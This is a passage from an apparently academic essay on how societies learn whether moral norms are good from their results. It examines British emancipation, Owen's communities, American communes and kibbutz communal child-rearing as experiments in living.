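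The criticism of the essays is fair, although Dewey also described deliberation as a thought experiment. It applies less well to *Moral Progress*, published seven years after Thomas's article. There the group tries out its proposals, and Kitcher praises tolerant communities whose members can live in different ways and compare the results. But an inquiry still ends when everyone affected *would* endorse the response under ideal conditions. No real group meets those conditions, so even after a trial, someone has to imagine what the group would say if it did.

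### Who designs the trial and reads the result

Anderson distrusts this kind of imagining. In the podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, 2018), she points out that people often think carefully about a real decision and still change their minds once they have lived with it. They are likely to do worse when they only imagine deciding, and they bring their biases with them. Her example is the French philosopher Condorcet, who wanted equal rights for women immediately but would have kept most slaves in slavery for decades. Like Kitcher, Anderson thinks that everyone must be able to accept moral principles. But she regards what people can accept as partly an empirical question, which philosophers are poorly placed to answer for everyone else.

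A real trial can go wrong in the same way if the powerful control it. Suppose only the managers had designed the firm's rule about messages, and they judged it by how much work got done. They might have called it a success without learning why some parents had cut their hours, or decided that those parents lacked ambition. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that a trial is more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected can help construct and interpret it. Her evidence comes from the labour systems that followed the abolition of slavery, in which the freed people won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them on principle.

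Participation helps partly because people know things about their own lives that observers do not, as Dewey suggests in his remark about the shoe. Anderson adds that the powerful can ignore what they hear as long as they can carry on as before. She therefore counts strikes, boycotts and refusals to obey as part of moral inquiry, because they show that people do not accept a norm and make this harder for others to ignore.

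Anderson compares these methods to double-blind trials in medicine, in which neither patients nor doctors know who received the real treatment. In both cases, she says, the precautions make a conclusion more reliable but do not guarantee that it is true. But the comparison is loose. A double-blind trial prevents people's hopes from influencing the result, whereas Anderson gives people with a stake in the result a larger say, so that one group's bias can check another's. This should work well when one side has had nearly all the say, but it gives less guidance when two groups have comparable power and each interprets the result in its own favour.

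Her condition is also hard to meet for norms for raising children, because small children cannot help design a trial. Their parents can speak for them, but parents have their own interests, such as being able to hold a job. The children can help interpret the trial only when they are older, so it may take twenty years just to hear from everyone who should have a say.

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) offers a way to judge a moral change earlier, by assessing the process that led to it instead of asking whether people like the outcome. If the change came about through learning, for example because people had corrected a bias or carried out experiments in living, there is reason to think it was progress. People can examine part of this process immediately, including whether those affected had a say in a new norm and whether critics can speak safely. This gives them some reason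 for confidence or doubt long before the main results arrive. But where the process includes an experiment in living, they still have to wait for the experiment to run.

### Can results supply their own standard?

Suppose that the firm's staff sleep better under the new rule but the firm earns less. The trial has shown both effects, but not which matters more. Critics' main objection to pragmatist ethics is that Dewey explains how to judge means but not ends. They argue that unless people have some final end that does not come from practice, they must either justify each value by another endlessly or let their existing desires settle the matter.

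Dewey replied that people do not fix their ends first and then look for the means. In one example from the encyclopedia, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and a fall would injure her seriously. By finding out what it would take to reach the lake, she learns that getting there is worth less to her than she had thought.

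A critic can point out that she was only applying another value, her own safety. Dewey agrees that deliberation always stops at something people value and do not examine at the time, but they can examine it on another occasion while taking something else for granted. He also denies that people only add up values whose weights are already fixed. A man who usually buys cheap, durable suits may put style first when he needs one for job interviews, because he sees that his usual priorities are wrong for the occasion.

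This reply avoids the simplest kind of circularity, which is using a standard to justify itself. The staff can use sleep to judge a rule about messages and later use something else to judge how much an hour of sleep is worth. Nobody has to know the final purpose of life before they begin. But the reply does not show that the revisions together lead to something better. Two societies could start with different values, revise them with equal care and end up with very different ones, each satisfied with the changes it had made. Kitcher partly accepts this. He thinks that different ethical traditions can make different kinds of progress, and that their differences are not always a matter of truth and falsehood.

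*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* raises an objection to Kitcher. He explains why ethics matters by the problem it first solved, the trouble caused by people's limited altruism. If that trouble is only unpleasant for the individuals concerned, solving it is prudent but not yet morally good. If it is morally bad, Kitcher has used a moral standard that did not come from his ideal conversation. Kitcher could answer that how people can best live together is a better question than what is good in itself. The paper replies that it is better only for someone who already shares his view of what moral questions are for, but leaves open whether another theory of the same type might succeed.

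Anderson's appeal to the process has a similar difficulty. To say that slaveholders were biased in their own favour, and that this made their moral judgment worse, she has to assume that the interests of slaves also count. She could try to test this assumption by looking at how societies fare when they deny it, but if she asks how everyone in those societies fares, she has already assumed it.

The pragmatists do not escape circularity altogether, but people can learn a good deal despite it. Scientists also use their current methods to improve those methods, and they can still discover mistakes because an experiment may fail however much they want it to succeed. Similarly, a norm can cause hunger, exhaustion or despair even in people who believe in it, as Mill found when he broke down while he was still a follower of Bentham. The circularity is more worrying for norms of upbringing, because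 these also shape the values of the people who will later judge them.

### What early complaints can show

On Dewey's view, people can begin to learn from a norm long before its final results arrive. New regrets, complaints and disapproval count as evidence against it, and they may come within days. He did not think people should take them at face value, since some regrets come only from an old habit that is slow to fade, and some complaints are unreasonable. But these explanations are also hypotheses that people can test.

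If the firm's staff dislike the new rule only because they are used to the old one, their complaints should fade within a few months. If new employees who never knew the old rule make the same complaints, this explanation is probably wrong. People's choices are also evidence. Anderson notes that American slaveholders claimed their slaves were better off than wage workers in the North. Yet slaves kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not move south to become slaves. This evidence was available without waiting for a new generation to grow up.

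A lack of complaints is harder to interpret. Kitcher discusses what he calls false consciousness, in which a society reserves certain ways of life for one group and the people it excludes agree that these are not for them. His main example is the restriction of women to their "proper roles". In the extreme case, he says, nobody complains. He therefore wants societies to review such restrictions from time to time even if nobody has challenged them.

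*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* objects that Kitcher's own theory gives people no reason for these reviews, since it holds that there is no problem until someone feels one. It adds that people almost always learn that something is morally wrong by being told. The objection seems too strong where a norm does physical harm. Babies put to sleep on their fronts could not complain about it, and their parents could not feel the added risk. Finding that front sleeping was linked to infant deaths gave people a good reason to change a norm that nobody had complained about, although it was not a discovery about values, since everyone already agreed that the deaths were terrible. People could look for other harms of this kind in regular reviews.

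Early complaints therefore let moral learning begin during the feedback delay, but they do not shorten the delay. They are good evidence that a norm is hurting someone now, if that person can recognise the harm and say so, but much weaker evidence about the norm's later effects. For example, we can learn little from a child's tears at the nursery door about how the child will do at school or at work. People who lose by a new norm may also notice at once, while those who will gain from it may be too young to know or not yet born. A society that acted only on early complaints would tend to drop norms whose harms appear early and keep those whose harms appear late.

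## British emancipation as an experiment

Enslaved people in the British Caribbean showed their opposition to slavery by running away, working slowly and rebelling, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped push Parliament to act. In May 1833 the Colonial Secretary, Edward Stanley, presented the House of Commons with a plan to end slavery. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, reports that he called it a "mighty experiment" and expected it to affect future generations and slaves in other countries' colonies. People then argued for more than thirty years about how it had turned out.

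### What Parliament tried

The law affected about 800,000 people. On 1 August 1834 children under six became free, and everyone else became an "apprentice" for four to six years. According to King's Collections, apprentices worked unpaid for their former owners for three quarters of the working week, earned wages for the rest, and could buy their freedom early if they saved enough. The owners received £20 million in compensation. *A Mighty Experiment* (Griffith-Hughes, 2003), a thesis on Jamaica, describes the apprenticeship as a period for turning enslaved workers into wage workers, under the supervision of salaried magistrates. Antigua skipped the apprenticeship and freed everyone in 1834. Elsewhere it ended on 1 August 1838, two years early, after protests in Britain and the colonies.

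People disagreed about what the experiment was testing. Stanley said it remained to be seen whether freed people would be less industrious than anyone else. The historian Seymour Drescher thinks the main criterion was whether free workers could produce more sugar, and more cheaply, than slaves in Cuba, Brazil and the United States (Marques 2003, a review of Drescher's *The Mighty Experiment*). American abolitionists also hoped to show that freedom improved education, religion and family life. Officials rarely recorded what the freed people themselves hoped for.

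Stanley had evidence from some earlier trials. The authorities in Antigua had freed 371 Africans taken from slave ships and 36 other slaves, and a witness knew of only one petty theft among them. The president of Venezuela told him that gradual emancipation since 1821 had reduced the number of slaves there from 100,000 to 25,000, and that farming was flourishing. Haiti looked much worse, because sugar exports had collapsed after the slaves freed themselves in a revolution. Stanley said Haiti proved nothing, since war had driven out capital and made property insecure. He had a point, but Venezuela had been at war too, and he did not ask how much of its recovery was due to peace.

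### What observers counted

Sugar was the easiest thing to count, because most of it went to Britain. *British Philanthropy and Jamaica Distress*, published in the *Westminster Review* in 1853, compared average sugar imports in the last three years of apprenticeship with those of 1849 to 1851. Sewell's *The Ordeal of Free Labor in the British West Indies* (1861), a book of letters he wrote for the *New York Times* while touring the islands, gives the fullest figures for Barbados.

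| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar from Jamaica, yearly average | 1,003,840 hundredweight (1836–38) | 612,109 hundredweight (1849–51) |
| Sugar from the other colonies, yearly average | 3,019,501 hundredweight (1836–38) | 3,191,949 hundredweight (1849–51) |
| Sugar exported from Barbados, yearly average | 20,000 hogsheads (1800–30) | 43,000 hogsheads (1851–58) |
| Pupils in Church of England day schools, Barbados | 1,574 (1834) | 6,180 (1858) |
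| Owners of less than five acres, Barbados | 1,100 (about 1844) | 3,537 (about 1859) |

Jamaica's sugar fell by about 39 per cent, while Barbados more than doubled its exports, counted in hogsheads (large barrels). The increase in Barbados was even larger by weight, because a hogshead held about 12 hundredweight in the late 1820s and at least 15 by 1859.

Labour was harder to measure. Planters estimated that Barbados had 81,000 field workers in 1832, and Sewell guessed that it had about 22,000 in 1859. The first number includes children, and the second is based on censuses that Sewell called deplorable. He also had figures from the governor for a single estate, which had made 140 hogsheads a year with 230 slaves and now made 194 with 90 free workers. The governor put the cost of labour at £10 12s. a hogshead under slavery and less than £4 under freedom. But the 230 slaves included children,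 the old and the sick, whom the owner had to feed. After emancipation, the workers had to support them out of their wages, so some of the saving was a cost shifted from the planter to the freed families.

The evidence on morals had similar problems. More pupils attended the church schools in Barbados, but the schools some estates had run under slavery had closed. The clergy reported growing congregations, and Sewell saw full churches, but he doubted that listening to a sermon made anyone behave better. Convictions for theft and other minor offences had apparently risen. Sewell warned against comparing them with earlier records, because under slavery the planters had punished most such offences themselves, and nobody outside the estate heard of them.

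### Thirty years of verdicts

On 13 August 1838, less than two weeks after full freedom began, the governor of Jamaica reported that people had spent the first of the month in thanksgiving and that he had not heard of one drunken person. Opponents of emancipation had predicted riot and revenge. Drescher finds that results had been fairly good under apprenticeship as well. There was no violence, living standards and religious observance rose, and sugar output fell only a little. These results encouraged the more radical abolitionists to campaign for an early end to apprenticeship.

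Over the next few years the two sides began to cite different evidence. *Extracts From Gurney's Winter In The West Indies*, which an American newspaper printed in May 1841, reported that free workers hoed twice as much ground in a day as slaves had. One abolitionist asked critics to be patient with Jamaica for another year or two. In 1842 a parliamentary committee blamed the fall in output on high wages and the difficulty of getting steady labour. Parliament had voted in 1841 to keep the tariff protecting West Indian sugar from slave-grown competition, but gave up that protection in 1846. According to Drescher, governments from then on regarded the British method of emancipation as one to avoid.

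In 1853 the *Westminster Review* calculated that total sugar imports from the colonies had fallen by about 5 per cent since apprenticeship, which it found disappointing but better than most people supposed. A footnote added that the 1852 crop was so large that the average for 1850 to 1852 was above that for 1836 to 1838. Fourteen years after full freedom, moving the period of comparison by a year could make emancipation look like either a failure or a success.

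In 1859 Sewell called emancipation an undoubted success in Barbados, and in 1862 the American abolitionist Lydia Maria Child said on the title page of *The Right Way the Safe Way* that the West Indies had proved her case. Yet in April 1867 a farming magazine was still disputing the belief that emancipation had brought "ruin and decay", according to a catalogue entry in the Mississippi Department of Archives and History's *Stone Collection*. The United States had already abolished slavery by then. Nearly 33 years had passed since August 1834, almost as long as the wait for results in the Norwegian nursery case.

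Historians still disagree. Drescher concludes that the opponents of abolition made better economic predictions than the abolitionists did, though they were wrong morally. Emmer, in *The Big Disappointment*, judges that most freed people gained personal freedom but lost income, and that their life expectancy and educational progress declined. The last part is hard to accept, because Emmer also says historians have no birth or death rates for freed people who left the plantations, and no records of their incomes. Colonial officials and planters had counted slaves carefully because slaves were property, and they took much less interest in free villagers.

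So the time needed to learn from emancipation depends on the question. People knew within weeks that freedom would not lead to a massacre, and within a few years that many freed people would leave the estates if they could get land. After thirty years they still disagreed about what emancipation had done to the sugar economy, and nobody can yet say with confidence what it did to the freed people's health or incomes.

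### What else changed

More time would not have settled the economic question, because too many other things changed at once. The price of sugar in London rose during apprenticeship, which hid some of the fall in output. After 1846 the islands had to compete in an increasingly open market, and dozens of British merchant houses failed. An older economic history, *The Industrial Revolution*, adds that subsidised beet sugar from the Continent later hurt the islands. A planter's bankruptcy in 1848 could have been due to the workers, the tariff, his creditors or all three.

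Many planters had also been in financial trouble long before 1834. Jamaica's assembly reported in 1792 that creditors had forced the sale of 177 estates in twenty years. Many owners lived in England, left their land to agents, and borrowed against the next crop. Their testimony is not much help either. Sewell noticed that planters seeking tariff protection in 1831 told Parliament that slave labour was very expensive, and that in 1837 some of the same men told Parliament it was cheap.

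The "before" figures are also a problem. The *Westminster Review* compared free labour with the years 1836 to 1838, when apprentices were no longer slaves but still worked under compulsion. Sewell compared the 1850s with the first thirty years of the century, when planters in Barbados used far less imported fertiliser. By the 1850s they were spending about $250,000 a year on guano, or roughly $10 per acre of cane. Sewell gave better farming some of the credit but thought cheaper labour mattered more, and his figures cannot separate the two.

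Comparing the colonies helped to some extent. Emancipation reached all of them, but sugar production fell heavily only in some, so emancipation alone cannot explain the fall. Sewell attributed the difference to the availability of land. Barbados had about 800 people to the square mile and almost no uncultivated ground, so freed people there had to work for the planters or starve. In Trinidad and British Guiana land was cheap, and many freed people left to farm for themselves.

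The law made the difference larger. A labourer in Barbados could usually rent a house only by promising to work for the landlord at about 20 cents a day, when the market rate was about 24. A tenant who refused could be evicted at short notice and lose the crops in the garden. Sewell called such a labourer "virtually a slave" and wrote that nobody could say emancipation had been thoroughly tested while this system lasted. Sugar was cheap in Barbados partly because the workers could not leave, which undermines Sewell's own verdict. He had proposed to judge emancipation by whether free labour made sugar more cheaply, and by that standard Barbados was the great success. Sewell thought the freed people of Trinidad and Guiana were better educated and wealthier than those of Barbados, although they had done more damage to the sugar estates.

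### What the freed people taught the abolitionists

In "The Quest for Free Labor", Anderson treats emancipation as an experiment about what freedom requires. She includes Haiti and the United States as well as Jamaica, and asks what people at the time thought each new labour system was testing. In her view, the freed people did much to answer the question of what freedom requires by contesting the terms of their work. This won them more freedom than many white abolitionists would have granted and partly corrected racist beliefs about them.

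The abolitionists' own plans support her. According to *Emancipation to Indenture*, abolitionist leaders readily accepted that the colonies would need police, vagrancy laws and master-and-servant laws to keep freed people at regular wage work. They often said they hoped the slaves would become "peasants", but *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* (2020) points out that they did not mean smallholders or tenant farmers. The Emancipation Act banned strikes and go-slows, and magistrates could punish apprentices for "indolence". EuropeNow's *Damon’s Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* explains that this offence depended on how willing to work the apprentices seemed to white observers.

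The freed people resisted apprenticeship until the government gave it up. Many women left the field gangs, and families bought or rented land where they could and worked for wages on the estates when it suited them. In Tobago a planters' newspaper complained of the labourers' "perverse selfishness" because they farmed large plots of their own and hired help at higher wages than the estates paid. The newspaper reported this as a failure of free labour, but these former slaves were running farms and employing people.

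Emmer reads the same behaviour differently. He says that planters offered higher wages and people still left, usually for a lower income, and concludes that slavery had failed to prepare them for a market economy. But these people had worked on plantations all their lives and knew what they were giving up. If they accepted less money to work for themselves, that is good evidence of how much they valued independence. This evidence came quickly, because people began making the choice as soon as apprenticeship ended.

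How much Britain learned is less clear. The planters brought in workers from India on fixed contracts, and late in the century, as Drescher notes, Britain and other European powers returned to brutal forced labour in Africa. Anderson claims only a partial correction, and some of it did not last. Her comparison also depends on what white abolitionists would have set up if nobody had resisted them. Their published plans make this easier to judge than most claims about what might have happened, but the abolitionists might have changed their minds for reasons other than resistance.

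### Whether slavery needed a trial

A critic of Mill and Dewey could object that these measurements were irrelevant, because slavery was wrong however much sugar Jamaica exported, and nobody needed an experiment to find that out. Stanley partly agreed. He told the Commons that the only question left was how to abolish slavery, and he attributed the public's determination to religious feeling and to a conviction that "things wrong in principle cannot be good in practice". When the resolutions passed that June, The Spectator's *News of the Week* observed that nobody had openly defended slavery, although many disliked the plan.

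Waiting for evidence would also have harmed people. Stanley showed that in Demerara, part of British Guiana, the average number of slaves fell from 72,722 to 67,741 over three successive three-year periods, while sugar production rose from 652,000 to 806,000 hundredweight. Owners there reported giving 199,500 lashes in 1831. Sewell published his verdict on Barbados 25 years after emancipation began. If Parliament had waited that long for evidence before acting, slaves in Demerara alone would have received about five million more lashes at the 1831 rate.

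One MP did suggest a better-designed trial. According to Hansard for 10 June 1833, another speaker said that Alexander Baring, the member for Essex, wanted to keep slavery in Jamaica while trying free labour in Trinidad. Baring replied that the plan was admittedly a doubtful experiment. Parliament would have learned more from comparing two islands than from changing every colony at once, but the comparison would have kept more than 300,000 people in slavery. Mill's rule that trials need willing participants excludes this design, however informative it might have been.

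Others wanted to wait until the slaves were fit for freedom. Stanley answered that this would put emancipation off indefinitely, because slavery kept people from education and gave them no reason to work hard, so they could become fit for freedom only by being free. People who demand to see the results of a change before allowing it may therefore be asking for evidence that only the change can produce.

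A pragmatist can accept most of this. By 1833 slavery had existed in the British Caribbean for about two hundred years, and its results were recorded in punishment returns and population figures. Judging an old norm by how people have fared under it requires no further waiting. But this doesn't fully answer the critic, who thinks slavery would have been wrong even if the slaves had been well fed and their numbers had grown. *How We Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) traces the collapse of the old consensus to Protestant activists. If Ryrie is right, argument played a larger part in Britain than Anderson thinks it did in America, although the Jamaican revolt also affected the timing of emancipation.

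A better reply is that people could know slavery was wrong without knowing what norms should replace it. In 1833 they disagreed about how long a transition should last, who should own the land, what a tenant should owe a landlord, and whether to keep a tariff. Hansard also records that the abolitionist leader Thomas Fowell Buxton called the final Bill neither safe nor satisfactory because the late changes all favoured the planters. Another MP agreed that emancipation must come but warned against a "hasty experiment" (Hansard, 7 June). Results helped with several of these questions. Four years of apprenticeship convinced many people that it was a bad system, and Barbados showed how much compulsion could survive in a rental agreement.

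The first premise of the argument about waiting, that people can judge some norms well only by their results, therefore holds for many replacement norms but not for the decision to end a grave and evident wrong. The distinction is not sharp, because some replacement norms are also evidently wrong before anyone tries them. In July 1833 the Monthly Repository argued that if the nation compensated the owners, there was no excuse for making the slaves compensate them again with their labour. That argument did not depend on how apprenticeship turned out. People also do not always recognise a grave wrong when they live with one, as most Europeans did not in 1700, so a society cannot simply list the norms that need no trial.

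The third premise also needs a qualification, because Parliament was right in 1833 to do what it treats as a failure, which is to make a change irreversible before the results are known. Drescher writes that British emancipation "might be irreversible, whatever the outcome". Only the arrangements around it could still be corrected, and Parliament ended apprenticeship after four years and tariff protection after twelve. The tenancy rules in Barbados lasted longer. Planters controlled the island's legislature, and 147 of its roughly 140,000 people voted in the last election before Sewell's visit.

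## What communities that tried a new way of life have shown

The Emancipation Act applied to everyone in the colonies, willing or not. Mill had asked for small trials by volunteers who could leave. Hundreds of communities have come close to such trials, and researchers have also measured how the children in the Israeli kibbutzim turned out.

### Owen's two villages

Robert Owen ran the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland and the village where his workers lived. He thought that well-housed workers who had gone to school before starting in the mill would behave better and produce more. By all accounts the mills made him a lot of money. In *A New View of Society* (1813–16) he called New Lanark an experiment and wrote that more than twenty years of experience had proved his principles, which he believed held for all people at all times.

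Nobody can check Owen's account because, as Schliesser points out, he published neither his data nor his methods. His profits show that the system could make money, but not that the workers' lives were better. The workers were employees, not volunteers, and their children learned Owen's principles from an early age, so their approval would be weak evidence. Owen called an earlier experiment by his father-in-law, David Dale, "very partial", and Schliesser takes him to mean that Dale had not fully controlled the workers' surroundings. Owen's tighter control may have reduced outside influences on his own experiment, but it also made it harder for the workers to tell him he was wrong.

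In 1825 Owen tried again at New Harmony, a village on the Wabash River in Indiana, this time with a community instead of a workforce. The Harmonists, a German Christian group who held their property in common, had founded the village in 1814 (Harison 2015, in *A New Social Question*). Owen's community broke up in 1827. Owen blamed the members' upbringing in a competitive society, while Josiah Warren, a member who became an individualist, blamed the pressure to conform. Two years was too short to settle this, because Owen's explanation could be tested only on people who had grown up in such a community. The Harmonists had moved to Pennsylvania, where their society lasted until the early twentieth century, although most of them were celibate.

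### How long communes last

The contrast between the Harmonists and Owen's followers fits a wider pattern. Richard Sosis, an anthropologist, reported in 2000 that religious communes in nineteenth-century America had outlasted secular ones. To find out why, Sosis and Bressler (2003) tested the theory of costly signalling in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, using data on the rituals and restrictions that 83 of these communes imposed on their members. According to the theory, a ban on alcohol or on contact with outsiders is easy for a believer to accept, but it puts off someone who only wants free meals. Strict rules should therefore leave a commune with members who are willing to work for each other. Sosis and Bressler found that religious communes with more of these requirements lasted longer, but they found no such link among secular communes.

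Religion may matter less than this suggests. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker studied 454 modern American communes. When they allowed for several influences at once, religion had no significant direct effect on survival. A commune's size, its age and whether it owned its land did matter. But if religion helps a commune attract members or buy land, an analysis that holds size and land ownership constant will leave out that indirect effect.

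Survival is a poor measure of the worth of a way of life. A commune can fail because it rents its land, even if life there is good. It can also survive because its rules put off everyone except the most devoted, so that its survival is partly a result of self-selection. Those same rules may be ones that would make most people miserable. Survival does show that a commune can support itself and find new members, which New Harmony never showed. Learning more than that requires looking at how the members and their children fared.

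### Children who slept away from their parents

A kibbutz is an Israeli community, usually of 400 to 900 people, whose members work for it and receive housing, food, schooling and other necessities in return. For most of the twentieth century, children in most kibbutzim slept in a children's house and spent time with their parents mainly in the afternoon and evening. In *"Children of the Dream" Revisited*, Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994) review seventy years of this practice. The early settlers were poor and lived in harsh, isolated places, so they put the children in the only brick building and slept in tents themselves. They also wanted to free women for other work and to bring up children who would care about the group. Educators later argued from psychoanalysis that sleeping elsewhere spared children damaging conflicts with their parents.

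At night, two women looked after all the children under twelve, making rounds and listening over intercoms. Different women took over each week, so when a baby woke, the woman who came was often someone it hardly knew. In a sample of 183 societies from around the world, researchers found none in which infants regularly slept away from their parents.

The best evidence on how communal sleeping affected infants comes from *Sleeping out-of-home in a kibbutz communal arrangement* (van IJzendoorn, Sagi and colleagues, 1994). It compared 23 infants who slept in communal houses with 25 who slept at home, all between 14 and 22 months old. Both groups spent their days in similar infants' houses, so the main difference was where they slept.

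The researchers used a standard procedure called the Strange Situation. A mother twice leaves her infant for three minutes, and observers watch how the infant responds when she returns. A securely attached infant may be upset when she goes but calms down when she comes back. An ambivalent infant wants to be held but also resists her. The people who rated the recordings did not know where each infant slept.

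Eleven of the 23 communal sleepers (48 per cent) were rated as secure, compared with 20 of the 25 home sleepers (80 per cent). On a newer scale with an extra category for disorganised behaviour, the rates of security were 26 and 60 per cent. The samples were small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the first difference runs from 6 to 58 percentage points.

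Families were not assigned to kibbutzim at random, so self-selection might explain the difference in attachment. The researchers found the groups much alike in the mothers' age, education, job satisfaction and anxiety about separation, and in the infants' temperament and quality of daytime care. The one exception was that mothers whose infants slept at home went away without them more often and for longer, but this did not explain the difference in attachment.

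Between eight months and two years after the observations, every communal kibbutz in the sample voted to let children sleep at home. Many had waited mainly because they could not afford to enlarge the family homes. The two groups of parents therefore probably did not differ much in how they felt about their children.

Confounding is harder to rule out. Aviezer and colleagues note that when children moved home, parents and caregivers also became more permissive and the caregivers lost influence. Researchers had not measured the effects of these changes separately. Night-time care is still the most plausible cause, because infants in the communal houses had a responsive mother by day and a near-stranger by night. Researchers also interviewed mothers about their own childhoods and classified their answers. The mother's classification matched her infant's in 76 per cent of home-sleeping pairs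 but only 40 per cent of communal pairs, which supports this explanation.

### What became of the children

Secure attachment is a proxy outcome, which parents care about mostly because they expect it to affect the child's later life. In the kibbutz, it was not a reliable guide to how children would fare later. When researchers followed up most of the children from an earlier attachment study at age five, those who had been securely attached to their *caregivers* as infants were more empathic and independent, but attachment to the mother alone predicted none of the measured outcomes.

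Other follow-ups also had mixed results. In the 1950s the psychologist Albert Rabin found that kibbutz infants were behind in social and verbal development, but a later, larger study found no lag. Rabin himself found none among ten-year-olds. Twenty years later, the people he had studied resembled a comparison group from less communal villages in education, achievements and how they functioned as husbands and wives, though there was some evidence that they found it harder to form intimate friendships.

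By 2020 many former kibbutz children were middle-aged or older, so Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran (2020) could compare two predictions in *Effects of Kibbutz communal upbringing in adulthood*. If sleeping communally in early childhood had shaped the children's personalities, some difficulty with closeness should have lasted all their lives. If the difficulty came from living in a tight group with strict ideals, it should have faded after they left at eighteen. The psychologists surveyed 1,185 adults aged 30 to 79, of whom 735 had slept communally as children and 450 had grown up outside the kibbutz.

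The average differences were small. On five-point scales, the kibbutz group scored 3.40 for comfort with closeness, against 3.53 for the others, and 3.75 for how well they thought they handled emotions, against 3.83. Each gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The groups did not differ significantly in anxiety about relationships or in avoiding them. But the gaps were larger among people with very low self-esteem, and the researchers suggest that communal upbringing did lasting harm to a vulnerable minority.

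This is plausible, but the survey cannot establish it. Low self-esteem may result from the upbringing, and people who volunteer through Facebook groups and friends may not be typical. The comparison group had never lived in a kibbutz, so the differences could come from any part of kibbutz life. The researchers left out 78 respondents who had grown up in a kibbutz but slept at home, although they would have made a more informative comparison group.

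### How communal sleeping ended

The title of Aviezer and colleagues' review refers to seventy years of collective child care, which implies that the practice began around 1924, though individual kibbutzim started at different times. The main dates, counted from 1924, are as follows.

| Date | Event | Years since about 1924 |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Doubts about communal sleeping are on record | About 30 |
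| 1958 | Rabin publishes the first systematic study of the children | 34 |
| 1985 | Researchers report secure attachment in 59 per cent of 85 communal infants, against 75 per cent of 36 in city day care | 61 |
| Early 1990s | Only 3 of 260 kibbutzim still have communal sleeping | Nearly 70 |
| 1994 | The comparison of communal and home sleepers appears | 70 |
| 2020 | The survey of adults appears | 96 |

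The feedback delay was therefore about 61 years if the 1985 study counts as the first good evidence, or 70 if the 1994 comparison was needed to attribute the result to the sleeping arrangements. The 1994 date is better, because the earlier study compared kibbutz infants with city infants, whose lives differed in many other ways. Publication accounts for some of the delay, since van IJzendoorn (1994), in *Attachment in context*, dates the start of the second study to around 1985. But little of the 70 years was needed for results to appear. The infants were under two when the researchers observed them, and a few kibbutzim had always let children sleep at home, so someone with a suitable test could have made the same comparison decades earlier.

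Almost every kibbutz had abandoned the practice by the time the comparison appeared, so the comparison cannot have caused the change. Parents, especially women, led it. Collective child care had not freed women from the double load of motherhood and work. Men had never taken up work as caregivers, and women were often frustrated with the jobs open to them. Many women devoted themselves more to motherhood instead and wanted their children at home. The kibbutzim had also become richer and could build larger houses, and younger members were less attached to the founders' ideals.

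In 1951 the British psychiatrist John Bowlby published a report on the harm young children suffer without a mother's care. It helped persuade kibbutz educators to pay more attention to infants' emotional needs, and kibbutzim lengthened maternity leave and later set aside time for mothers to visit during the day. These changes softened the system and may have strengthened the parents' case against communal sleeping.

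It is harder to say how much of this was moral learning. Prosperity and a loss of faith in the old ideals could have ended communal sleeping even if it had done no harm. But parents had seen some of its effects themselves, and infants in the communal houses cried about ten times a week on average. Once children moved home, most parents were satisfied, including many who had opposed the move. One researcher measured the sleep of children aged one to six before the move and a year later, and found they slept more soundly at home, even though the family homes were overcrowded. The children were also a year older by then, but they now slept about as well as children from ordinary families.

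Former kibbutz children also had a say, partly by leaving. In The Jewish Independent's *From kibbutz to Perth*, Nachshon Goltz recalls that all 18 children in his year left because they did not want to bring up their own children in the same way, and that two or three later returned. This is one man's account of other people's motives, but it shows that the parents' generation had to wait to learn whether their children would want to raise families as they had. Doubts arose in the 1950s, when the first children raised in the system were old enough to be parents. One would expect this timing if Mill was right that a community is tested by the children it brings up.

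In *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children*, Aviezer, Sagi and Van Ijzendoorn argue that communal sleeping was "predestined to end". This seems too confident for a practice that lasted about two generations. In the early years, the brick children's house may well have been the best place for a child. Parents who gave up communal sleeping in 1980 had safe, solid homes, so they were not necessarily correcting a mistake by the founders.

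The kibbutzim also kept much of what worked. From the age of three or four months, infants who slept at home still spent about nine hours a day, six days a week, in the infants' house. Their rate of secure attachment was similar to that of city children. Members could keep the daytime care and drop communal sleeping because some kibbutzim had combined daytime care with sleeping at home.

### Equal sharing and the people who left

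Kibbutz members also shared their income equally, whatever work they did, and this lasted for most of the twentieth century. Abramitzky, in *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality–Incentives Trade-off*, explains why an economist would have expected it to break down. Able people could earn more elsewhere, so they had a reason to leave, while people who would earn little elsewhere had a reason to join. Nye (2020), in *The Limits of the Commune*, a review of Abramitzky's book on the subject, attributes the early success to the founders' commitment, the special circumstances of Israel's founding and well-designed rules on behaviour and entry.

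In the late 1980s, a financial crisis hit some kibbutzim much harder than others, which let Abramitzky study what had held them together. In *The Limits of Equality* (2007), he reports that the most productive members were the most likely to leave. The wealthier kibbutzim stayed more equal and lost fewer members, because staying was worth more to them.

By 1970, kibbutzim had tried equal sharing for half a century, and an observer could fairly have concluded that it succeeded when members were committed and finances were sound. Those decades did not show how the norm would fare without these conditions. Some consequences of a norm appear only under strain, and nobody can say in advance when the strain will come, so a trial can run for decades without testing the conditions that later cause it to fail.

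### What small trials leave out

Mill's warning about select members applies to the founders of the kibbutzim, who were young idealists ready to live in tents and share everything. Their children did not choose this life, but those who disliked it could leave as adults.

A community that people can leave tends to lose its critics. If Goltz is right about his year, a visitor who interviewed only the remaining members would have heard from two or three of the 18. Researchers can deal with this by following everyone who started, including those who moved away. Rabin did roughly this when he went back to the same people after twenty years, and Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran surveyed adults whether or not they still lived in a kibbutz. By contrast, a visitor to an American commune that broke up in the 1840s could have talked to its members only while it lasted.

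Small size causes a different problem when the effect of a norm depends on how many people follow it. The norm may fail in a small trial even though it might work well for a whole country. Suppose the parents in one village agree not to pay for private tutors. Their children may do worse in competitive exams than children from the next village, and the parents may conclude that the agreement was a mistake. If every village made the same agreement, no child would lose a place because of it.

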